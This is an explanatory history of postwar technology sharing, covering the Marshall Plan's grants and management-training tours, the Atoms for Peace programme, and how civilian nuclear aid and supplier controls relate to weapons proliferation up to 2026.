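Officials may have sent more money to provinces that were going to do well anyway, so Bianchi and Giorcelli use wartime bombing to isolate the effect of the grants. After Italy's surrender in September 1943, Allied aircraft attacked roads, railways and German troops to help their own armies advance. Where the bombs fell depended mostly on where the fighting was, and hardly at all on how prosperous a province had been. The more heavily bombed provinces later got more money to rebuild. A typical difference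 in bombing between provinces (one standard deviation) was associated with 22% more in grants.

The same difference in bombing was associated with 10% more wheat and corn after 1952, and 19% more grapes. Better transport was probably the reason, because reconstruction money had a very large effect on perishable fruit and no measurable effect on nuts, which keep for months. Farmers in the provinces with more grants also bought more tractors. The number of farm workers fell by an extra 21%, and growing industries and services hired those who left.

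The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80% of their grants on new infrastructure, such as second railway tracks, while the least bombed fifth spent 98% on restoring what had been there before.

The method works only if bombing affected later farm output through the grants and in no other way. The timing supports this assumption, since the gains appeared only after the first projects were finished, nearly ten years after the first air raids. But comparing provinces can't show how much Italy gained as a whole, because some firms and workers may simply have moved to places with better roads.

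The study weakens one part of the case against the plan, the claim that the aid came too late to matter for repairs. Eichengreen and Uzan base this claim on the fact that by the end of 1946 Western Europe's railways were carrying nearly as much freight as before the war. But in Italy, American officials still classed 44% of railways and 77% of roads as unusable after that date, and serious rebuilding had barely begun.

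### The productivity programme

A small part of the plan shared knowledge instead of goods. American experts had hoped that European productivity would quickly reach American levels once Marshall money restored the infrastructure. But a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study of more than 200 factories found that many used methods American firms had used in the 1920s. James Silberman, the official behind the study visits that followed, thought bad management was a bigger problem than war damage.

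*Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) reports that about 24,000 Europeans went on 1,500 tours of American firms between 1952 and 1958. A group of 15 to 20 managers from one industry spent four to six weeks visiting plants, then wrote a technical report with drawings, photographs and output figures for colleagues at home. They learned how to set standard procedures, manage and motivate workers, and improve a production process. American experts made follow-up visits for up to three years. Giorcelli puts the cost at 1.5% of Marshall Plan spending, while other estimates are below 1%.

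The organisers chose host factories whose size and standard the visitors could hope to match in ten years. The hosts showed their current methods, though sometimes not their latest ones. The United States also lent European firms money for new equipment, on condition that they bought advanced American machines.

Silberman and two co-authors later claimed that firms commonly raised productivity by 25% to 50% after a visit. Crafts is sceptical, because nobody at the time compared these firms with similar ones that had stayed at home, and Silberman was judging his own programme. In Britain, industries that received a report from a study team improved no faster than others. Crafts blames weak competition, which let inefficient firms survive, and workers who resisted new methods.

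A budget cut later made a proper comparison possible in Italy. In the first half of 1951, 3,624 small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions applied for training, machines or both. That December, as the Korean War took more of its money, the United States cut the programme to a single province in each region. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares the firms that got what they had applied for with firms that had applied for the same thing but were outside the chosen provinces. Before the cut, the two groups were similar in size and productivity and were growing at similar rates.

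The firms that sent managers to the United States did better for at least fifteen years. Those that received machines improved too, but their gains levelled off. Giorcelli's 2016 draft of the study gives these figures for productivity, relative to the firms that missed out:

| Time since the programme began | Management training | American machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16.5% higher | – |
| 5 years | – | 8.7% higher |
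| 10 years | – | 19.8% higher |
| 15 years | 52.3% higher | No further gain after year 10 |

The effects of the training lasted because firms went on to invest more, spent more on training their own staff and were more likely to hire managers with degrees. Firms that received both training and machines gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

This is strong evidence that the training worked for the firms that got it, but it doesn't show that the plan caused Europe's boom. The programme in Italy began as the plan was ending, and only 532 firms there received management training. Those firms had also volunteered, so others might have gained less.

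### Money compared with know-how

Sharing know-how seems to have been better value for money. A trained manager could keep making improvements and teach others, and American firms could still use the methods they had shared. The firms risked stronger competition later, but they limited that risk by withholding some of their newest methods.

But know-how could not have replaced the money in 1948. Better management would have done little for a cotton mill without cotton, and hungry people needed food at once. Money also paid for things that lasted, such as the Italian roads and railways. Knowledge took longer to bring benefits and depended on firms that were willing and able to use it.

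In a rough parallel to the Marshall Plan, the Soviet Union helped China build 156 large industrial projects in the 1950s, sending modern machinery to some plants and training engineers and supervisors at others. Giorcelli and Li, in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, find that the transfer of know-how had permanent effects. So the advantage of training was not limited to Italian firms or to market economies.

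Poorer countries might not have gained as much from either kind of help. Western Europe already had working courts and long experience of markets. Crafts notes that aid has not, on average, raised growth in developing countries, and doubts that a "Marshall Plan for Africa" would match the results that De Long and Eichengreen claim for the original.

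## Atoms for Peace, 1953 to 1957: from secrecy to export

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States mostly shared goods such as cotton, coal and food. Nuclear technology was harder to share because other countries could use it to make weapons. In the first years after the war, the United States kept it even from Britain, whose scientists had helped develop the atomic bomb.

Congress wrote this policy of secrecy into law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The version President Truman signed allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data", a term that covered civilian as well as military information. The law also barred private companies from owning nuclear fuel, which gave them little reason to develop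 reactors, according to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory.

The main early exception was radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that doctors use in treatment and biologists use to trace substances through the body. Truman offered them to foreign researchers in 1947. Krige explains in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* that recipients had to report on their work every six months and let in visiting scientists of any nationality, so the United States could see what they were doing. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, opposed even this sharing and blocked a small shipment of radioactive phosphorus to the University of Helsinki because it might reach the Soviet Union.

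By 1953 this secrecy was achieving much less. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952. Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union all had reactors running or in development. By 1951 Britain and Canada were supplying isotopes on much easier terms than the United States was. The law was now also holding American companies back from a new market.

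### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends. Much of the overlap is in the fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, only about seven are uranium-235, which splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment means removing uranium-238 so that uranium-235 makes up a larger share. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms and loses no uranium-235, it has to remove this many atoms of uranium-238:

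| Typical use | Share of uranium-235 | Atoms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Many power reactors | 4% | 825 |
| Early American research reactors abroad | 20% | 965 |
| Bombs | 90% | 992 |

A country that can make fuel enriched to 20% has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material, and it can do the rest with the same kind of equipment.

A bomb can also be made from plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing means dissolving the used fuel and chemically separating the plutonium, which can then be used in new fuel or in a weapon. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor for nuclear weapons. A country that exports reactors but keeps enrichment and reprocessing to itself can therefore keep some control over what its customers do. It has less control over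 customers whose reactors run on natural uranium, because they don't need enriched fuel.

### The speech and the fuel bank

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower accepted that the nuclear knowledge several countries had would eventually spread to others, possibly all of them. He proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments give uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

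Eisenhower also presented the bank as a step towards disarmament, since material given to the agency could not go into bombs. Initial contributions would be small, and governments could make them without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system.

The disarmament part failed. David Fischer, in *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, explains that the agency was meant chiefly to reduce Soviet and American stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow. Eisenhower had three other main tasks in mind for it, but when it began work in 1957, none of the four was likely to happen soon. The Soviet Union rejected the disarmament proposal, and Krige reports that the American arsenal grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960.

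Eisenhower's aides suggested an American contribution that the United States could easily spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, accepted the plan but cautioned that weapons would remain the higher priority for some time, according to Touran's *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (2019), a reader's notes on the AEC's official history by Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl.

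The fuel bank didn't become a major supplier either. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union offered 50 and Britain 20. But countries had little reason to get fuel from the agency when they could get it directly from the United States. American law did not let the AEC give the agency better terms than it gave American users. A June 1958 progress report, attached to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, warned that this would make it hard for the agency to compete with direct deals.

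The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces later plans for an international fuel bank back to Eisenhower's speech. In 2006 former US senator Sam Nunn offered the agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to create one. Georgia Tech's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank* says the offer required other donors to contribute twice as much, in money or fuel. *International nuclear fuel bank reaches needed amount in contributions to move forward* (Digges, 2009) reports that Kuwait completed the sum with $10 million in 2009.

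The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its first fuel in 2019, nearly 66 years after the speech. It holds roughly enough fuel for one large power reactor, as a reserve for countries that lose their normal supply. Its backers hoped it would persuade countries not to build their own enrichment plants. Eisenhower had wanted a bank to shrink the great powers' weapons stocks and bring electricity to poor regions.

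### Direct deals with other countries

Governments took almost three years to agree on the agency's founding statute. In the meantime, the United States planned to help "friendly" countries directly. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1954) called these efforts interim programmes, but they became the main part of Atoms for Peace.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, allowed American companies to build and own reactors, though the government still controlled the supply of enriched fuel. It also allowed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to share civilian technology with any country that signed an "agreement for cooperation" and promised to use what it received only for peaceful purposes.

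Turkey signed the first research agreement in June 1955. It could lease up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the American Presidency Project. A month later, in *Remarks at the Research Reactor Building, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), Eisenhower counted agreements with 24 countries. By June 1958 the United States had 41 agreements in force, with 39 countries and West Berlin.

A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments and making isotopes, and generates no electricity. The United States offered to pay half the cost of one, up to $350,000. In the first half of 1958 it committed eight grants of that size, a total of $2.8 million. The Marshall Plan spent about that much every five hours in its first year. By June 1958 American companies had built, started or won contracts for 25 research reactors in 16 countries, but only six American-built reactors were in use abroad.

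**Fuel.** In February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for other countries, most of it for sale or lease. The AEC charged foreign buyers about the same as American ones, and in November 1956 it cut the price of 20% enriched uranium from $25 to about $16 a gram. It normally limited exports to 20% enrichment. In March 1958 it began to allow up to 90% for research reactors, partly because manufacturers struggled to make sound fuel elements at 20%. Countries had to accept stricter controls to get the more highly enriched fuel, and each reactor core could contain no more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235.

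**Training.** A school that opened in 1955 at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had enrolled 328 foreign students by June 1958. Since 1949, another 255 had learned to use radioisotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

**Information.** By February 1956 the AEC had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports. It released about a third completely and made another quarter available to engineers in industry. A further release, announced in December 1956, was meant to cover everything essential for designing, building and operating a civilian power reactor.

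The United States presented much of this material at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. The IAEA counts 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. The news report *Industrial Use of Atom* says that on the second day Strauss handed over eight volumes of technical information, including details of six reactor types. The Americans also flew in a working research reactor, which 50,000 people came to see, and sold it to Switzerland for $180,000.

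The openness also benefited the United States. Its scientists got a rare chance to judge Soviet nuclear research, and they were surprised by how good it was.

The United States released this information before its first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in December 1957. The United States therefore shared the information before meeting its own needs, but nobody yet knew whether nuclear power would be profitable.

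### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In October 1956 an international conference unanimously approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed. The agency began work in Vienna in 1957. Its tasks were to promote civilian nuclear energy and to run safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. Soviet support for the statute was one of the programme's clearer diplomatic successes.

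The agency was small, with a 1958 budget of $4 million. According to a 1959 State Department report, the United States was paying half of its operating costs, and there was concern that direct deals between countries were undercutting it. But the agency did give the United States a way to help countries with which it had no agreement. In 1960 these included neutral Finland and communist Yugoslavia, according to another progress report, sent to the National Security Council by its executive secretary, Lay.

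### Who got what

The scope of the 41 agreements in force in June 1958 differed clearly by region. Some covered only research, while others also covered reactors for generating electricity.

| Region | Research only | Including power |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Turkey | 8 | 9 |
| Latin America | 12 | 0 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 8 | 0 |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1 | 2 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 |

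The only African country was South Africa, which mined uranium. Poorer countries were not completely barred from power agreements. Brazil, Peru and Venezuela had signed them, as had Japan, but none of these agreements was in force yet.

Even research reactors went mainly to richer countries at first. The classified *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) lists 16 that American companies had sold abroad. Twelve were for Western Europe, two for Japan, one for Brazil and one for Venezuela.

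By then, the State Department and AEC had concluded that poorer countries would have to wait a long time for nuclear electricity. Their programmes there focused on basic training, research facilities, and isotopes for medicine and farming. This was sensible for countries with few engineers and small electricity grids, since nuclear power was still too expensive even in the United States. But it fell far short of the electricity Eisenhower had promised the power-starved areas of the world.

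Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, wanted a more ambitious "Atomic Marshall Plan" that would immediately help India, Japan, Brazil and Italy build power reactors. According to Touran's notes, the AEC and the State Department stalled until enthusiasm faded.

They were much keener on a plan for Euratom, the nuclear organisation of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In June 1958 the administration was preparing to lend Euratom up to $135 million for American-designed power stations, guarantee the cost of making their fuel elements for ten years, and sell it 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. So far that fiscal year, the administration had committed $121,000 in equipment grants, for isotope training in Lebanon and Ecuador and two mobile laboratories for the IAEA.

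Some of this technology would have spread without American help. Fifty British companies came to the trade fair at the 1955 Geneva conference, compared with 16 American ones, and Britain was soon negotiating to sell power reactors to Japan and Italy. Argentina built a research reactor itself and hoped to export the type for under $100,000. American policy made the biggest difference to the spread of information. The United States gave away nuclear knowledge it had developed with public money, while Britain charged for its own.

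### What recipients had to accept

A country that bought American fuel generally had to keep records, admit inspectors and send used fuel to the United States for reprocessing, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The AEC offered to buy the plutonium for $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States kept its enrichment plants and weapons designs to itself.

These conditions covered only what the United States supplied. They did not require a recipient to give up nuclear weapons altogether, which most countries later agreed to do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. France had a power agreement with the United States from November 1956 while it was building its own plant to separate plutonium.

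Allies also got easier terms. Euratom would be allowed to inspect itself under principles agreed with the United States, although the IAEA's director general thought his agency should do the inspections. American officials defended the exception by citing Euratom members' ties to NATO and American support for European unity.

The 1957 report says that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, were reluctant to become too closely tied to the United States for fuel, and that they and others seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material. India also appeared determined to avoid safeguards. A supplier's terms have less effect on a country that can and will do the work itself.

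### A sincere offer or a Cold War campaign?

Hewlett and Holl take Eisenhower's moral purpose seriously. In Touran's summary of their account, Eisenhower felt a duty to find something redeeming in the engineering that had produced nuclear weapons. The peace researcher Sophia Hatz and a co-author describe Atoms for Peace as both a Cold War strategy and a "grand bargain", in which countries got peaceful technology in return for accepting oversight and limits on weapons. That second description fits the later treaty better than the agreements of the 1950s, which required much less.

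Krige calls the programme a propaganda exercise meant to distract from the growth of the American arsenal. Kenneth Osgood makes a similar case in *Total Cold War* (2006). Good evidence supports this view. C. D. Jackson, whom Eisenhower recruited from Time Incorporated to help with the campaign, wanted to challenge the Soviet Union's "near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda".

One part of Krige's explanation can't be right, however, because the speech came almost three months before Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in March 1954 whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Krige presents the speech as a response to the outcry over Bravo, but the outcry could only have given the administration a reason to keep promoting the peaceful atom.

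Business interests were involved too. Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge* identifies the US representative in international atomic energy negotiations, Morehead Patterson, as president of American Machine & Foundry. The company's nuclear branch later sold four of the 16 reactors on the 1957 list. The market for research reactors was too small to explain the whole programme, but officials hoped the market for power reactors would become large. They also expected that building power stations abroad, where electricity cost more, would help American designers cut costs at less expense to the US government.

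In *The Wretched Atom* (2021), Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues that the United States used grand promises about nuclear technology to gain influence over poorer countries and secure raw materials, while steering those countries towards isotopes and agricultural research. The pattern of agreements fits this argument. Access to foreign uranium was one of the programme's official objectives, and Belgium, Brazil and Argentina, all major suppliers according to Krige, were among the first countries to sign. But few poor countries could have run a power station in 1957, so the pattern of agreements alone doesn't show that the United States was holding them back.

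The secret progress reports are probably the best evidence of motive, because officials wrote them for each other. The 1957 report lists the programme's basic purposes as helping other countries gain the material benefits of atomic energy and winning political and psychological advantages for the United States. It discusses tying uncommitted Asian countries to America's friends, but also the danger of overselling the technology to poor countries. Officials seem to have wanted recipients to benefit, and to have given most where doing so also strengthened an ally.

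### The programme by mid-1958

Atoms for Peace reached more countries than the Marshall Plan and cost the United States far less. Its greater danger was that recipients might use what they learned to build weapons, and in 1958 nobody could tell how serious that danger would prove.

| Measure | Atoms for Peace |
|---|---|
| How much | 41 agreements; 25 research reactors built, under way or on order, with six American-built reactors in use; nearly 600 trainees; a large release of technical information |
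| To whom | 39 countries and West Berlin, none in the Soviet bloc; power agreements mainly with Western Europe |
| On what terms | Peaceful use of whatever the United States supplied, inspections, and American control over used fuel; easier terms for Euratom |
| How soon | Isotopes two years after the war; the first research reactor agreement ten years after it |
| At what cost to the giver | Little money, since most fuel was for sale or lease; a risk of helping other countries towards weapons |
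| For how long | Still growing after four and a half years, with some agreements due to run for ten years or more |

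## How nuclear technology spread and suppliers tightened the terms, 1958 to 2026

In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had largely paid for as foreign aid, which showed that a recipient could turn civilian nuclear help into a weapon. The main suppliers then tightened their terms, even for some reactors they had already sold.

### India's aid reactor and its first bomb

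India's leaders wanted nuclear technology before anyone offered to share it. Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be the country's first prime minister, said in January 1947 that atomic energy could serve war or peace and that India would develop it "to the fullest". In *Ploughshares and Swords*, Sarkar (2022) argues that Nehru and the scientists in charge cared most about freedom of action. They dealt with many foreign suppliers and deliberately left it unclear which equipment was civilian and which was military.

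Canada supplied a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. *Exporting Disaster*, a 1996 campaign report on Canadian reactor sales, gives the cost as about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme. In 1956 the United States agreed to provide heavy water for the reactor, which gave it its name, CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, United States).

Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, slows the neutrons in a reactor while absorbing very few of them. The reactor can therefore run on natural uranium, which India could supply itself. Heavy-water reactors also produce plutonium efficiently. The IAEA had no safeguards when Canada sold the reactor, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out, so the suppliers relied on India's promise of peaceful use.

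CIRUS started up in July 1960. By 1964 US intelligence had a report that India was changing the reactor's fuel every six months, unusually often for research. Frequent changes suit bomb-making because plutonium left longer in a reactor absorbs more neutrons and becomes harder to use in a weapon. Hughes (1964), in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, told the US Secretary of State that India had taken the first deliberate decision towards a bomb. It wanted weapons-grade plutonium, or the capacity to make it, available on demand and free of safeguards.

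Both suppliers saw the danger and warned India. Around 1970 India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told it directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) also describes an American warning that October, in which the State Department told India that nobody could distinguish a "peaceful" nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would break its agreements with the United States.

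India exploded its device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Schneider, a State Department official, acknowledged in a cable that day (*Indian Nuclear Explosion*, 1974) that India had never accepted the American reading of its 1956 promise, and found no deceit in what Indian officials had said about their research. India's reading was convenient, but American scientists had also spent years studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions.

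Canada responded by cutting off reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, but it valued India's friendship and took Canada's place as a supplier. CIRUS later produced much of the plutonium for India's weapons.

India made its bomb from what other countries had supplied for peaceful use. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) describes India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from such imports. But India had uranium, trained physicists and a determined government, so it might well have built a similar reactor without help a few years later.

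### Other weapons programmes

Other countries also drew on foreign or civilian technology:

- France helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s, and Israel told the United States that the reactor was for peaceful research.
- South Africa received a research reactor and training from the United States, then built its own enrichment plant and six bombs, which it later dismantled.
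- Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor much like CIRUS, but American pressure ended its weapons effort.
- The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to Urenco, a European producer of reactor fuel.
- North Korea got its first research reactor from the Soviet Union and later built a larger one in secret.

Suppliers were more to blame in some of these cases than in others. Khan stole the designs he used, but France gave Israel the equipment it needed to make plutonium.

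### The promise in Article IV

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent that, and together led the negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. The other members promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

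The members without weapons got two promises in return. Under Article VI, the nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing countries.

Many of these states say suppliers have not kept the Article IV promise. They object that a group of exporters sets the rules without them and discourages sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to countries that accept every inspection the treaty requires. They also point out that India, which never signed the treaty, later obtained civilian technology while keeping its bombs.

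Suppliers reply that Article IV applies only to members that honour their promise not to seek weapons, and that it does not oblige a company to sell any particular product. They also worry that a country could build an enrichment plant under inspection and, in Asterisk's phrase, come within "a screw's turn" of a bomb without breaking the treaty.

The complaint is strongest on enrichment and reprocessing, because the treaty makes no exception for them. But high costs and small grids, which also held poor countries back in the 1950s, probably do more than suppliers' refusals to explain why so few poor countries have nuclear electricity. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station.

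### Changing the terms after the sale

The first big change came in mid-1974, when the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because customers had already booked the full capacity of its plants. It also made some existing foreign contracts conditional. These changes had little to do with weapons, but they meant that countries that had bought American reactors, or planned to, could no longer count on getting fuel for them. European governments expanded their own enrichment, and in 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany in a deal that included enrichment and reprocessing technology.

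India's test gave suppliers a reason to coordinate. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of items that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. The main exporters also began meeting in London, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are voluntary, but they make it harder for a buyer to get looser terms by making sellers compete.

The United States also tried to stop individual sales. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), lists proposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Every buyer said it needed the technology for civilian energy. In each case the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the export or strengthening the safeguards.

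Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. To receive American nuclear exports, a country without recognised nuclear weapons now had to accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all its nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, says the law would not exist if investigators had not uncovered the American heavy water in CIRUS. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

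The law had its most disputed effect at Tarapur, north of Bombay, where the American company General Electric had built India's first nuclear power station:

1. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched fuel for Tarapur for 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel there and accepted safeguards on the plant.
2. The plant opened in 1969, and American fuel kept arriving after the 1974 test.
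3. The 1978 law required India to open all its other nuclear facilities to inspection as well. India refused, arguing that it had kept the Tarapur agreement and that Congress could not add conditions to it.
4. President Jimmy Carter approved further shipments in 1980 over the objections of the US nuclear regulator, and the Senate narrowly let them go ahead.
5. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

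India had a fair complaint, because its bomb had not come from Tarapur and it had not turned inspectors away from the plant. The United States also had a reasonable fear, because fuel for Tarapur freed India to use its own uranium elsewhere. Other buyers could see that a later Congress might rewrite a 30-year promise.

### India's exemption in 2008

Thirty-four years after the test, suppliers changed the terms again, this time in India's favour. President George W. Bush wanted closer relations with India, partly to counterbalance China. Congress passed a law in 2006 permitting nuclear trade with India, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards rule in September 2008.

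India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. It closed CIRUS in 2010 and signed a contract to buy Canadian uranium in 2015.

The Bush administration had predicted that the agreement would lead to reactor sales. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter controls, no American company has sold India a reactor since. The exemption helped India get foreign uranium more than it helped American exporters.

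### Did sharing spread nuclear weapons?

Civilian nuclear help contributed to India's bomb. Since 2009, political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to try to find out how often this happens.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analyses more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. This held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and extends the argument in the 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*.

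In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower kind of help, the sharing of enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is easier to explain than Fuhrmann's result, because making the nuclear material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. Kroenig also argued that powerful states have the most reason to withhold such technology, since a country with nuclear weapons is harder for them to coerce.

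In 2010 Christoph Bluth and several other scholars, including Kroenig, debated Fuhrmann's findings in the journal *International Security*. The critics doubted that ordinary civilian cooperation caused weapons programmes, and Kroenig saw the main danger in enrichment and reprocessing. In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving technical help with the fuel cycle from the IAEA were more likely to pursue weapons.

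Miller asked instead whether nuclear power stations lead to weapons. For every country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country started a weapons programme the following year. The numbers of starts below are calculated from his percentages.

| Power reactors in the country | Chance of starting a weapons programme each year | Approximate number of starts |
|---|---|---|
| None operating | 0.25% | 14 |
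| At least one operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |

In the bottom half of the table, countries with a reactor built or under way were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a weapons programme. This seems to support Fuhrmann, but these countries also tended to be richer and more industrialised, which makes both reactors and bombs easier to build. Once Miller allowed for this, their odds of starting a programme were only 40% higher, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

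Miller ran nine versions of the analysis, using three measures of nuclear energy. In seven, countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. Among countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

He suggests two reasons why power stations might not lead to bombs. Intelligence agencies and inspectors watch countries with power stations, so a secret weapons programme is easier to detect. These countries also have more to lose from sanctions, because most of them depend on imported fuel and equipment. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes.

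But only about 15 weapons programmes started in nearly half a century, so a single country can change the result. Before Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the apparent link between reactors and weapons was close to statistical significance. It weakened considerably when he left out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. His results make a very large effect unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

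The studies also disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Miller left out research reactors, such as the one that produced the plutonium for India's first bomb. Fuhrmann counted signed agreements, including power agreements with more than 20 countries that never began building a power reactor. Research reactors and training could help a weapons programme, and power stations running on imported fuel could still make a country easier to restrain.

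### Countries that want bombs also want reactors

The hardest problem for all these studies is selection bias. Countries do not receive nuclear help at random, and some of the reasons they seek or receive it are also reasons to want a bomb.

Suppose there are 100 countries, 20 of which have a dangerous rival. Each threatened country has a 30% chance of seeking a bomb, and each safe country a 2% chance, whether or not it receives a reactor. Suppliers give reactors to 15 of the threatened countries and 15 of the safe ones. On average, 4.8 of the 30 recipients will seek a bomb, or 16%, compared with 2.8 of the other 70, or 4%. Recipients are four times as likely to seek a bomb, even though the reactors have no effect.

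Real suppliers have behaved somewhat like this. In another study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann finds that suppliers helped allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country in the last group has at least one serious rival and may want a bomb for that reason. A government that has already decided to build a bomb may also ask for a reactor to gain trained staff, plutonium or a cover story. In France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, work on power reactors began only after the weapons programme had started.

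Selection can also hide a danger, because if suppliers refuse the most suspicious buyers, the countries that receive help will look safer than average. Many recipients were American allies that had less need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

Researchers can allow for known differences, such as wealth, alliances and past conflicts, but not for a leader's private intentions, which individual histories can help reveal. India's leaders wanted to keep a military option open, and the CIRUS reactor gave them plutonium sooner and more cheaply than they could have produced it alone. That supports the view that sharing makes a bomb easier to build for a country already interested in one. The evidence that sharing creates that interest is much weaker.

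Nuclear weapons have spread much less than Kennedy feared. Nine countries have them today, and only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired them after India's test. Dalton (2026) calls American efforts to limit the spread remarkably effective and credits controls, security alliances and frequent cooperation with the Soviet Union. Sharing civilian technology therefore did not lead to a large number of nuclear-armed states, but it took place alongside strong pressure to prevent that outcome.

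### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

The United States has relaxed some of its own terms. In November 2025 President Donald Trump dropped the long-standing US opposition to uranium enrichment in South Korea. The two governments are now negotiating what South Korea may do, without any transfer of American enrichment technology.

An agreement with Saudi Arabia could go further. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed it in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Earlier talks stalled because the United States wanted Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection system that lets the IAEA look for undeclared activity. The Trump administration dropped both demands.

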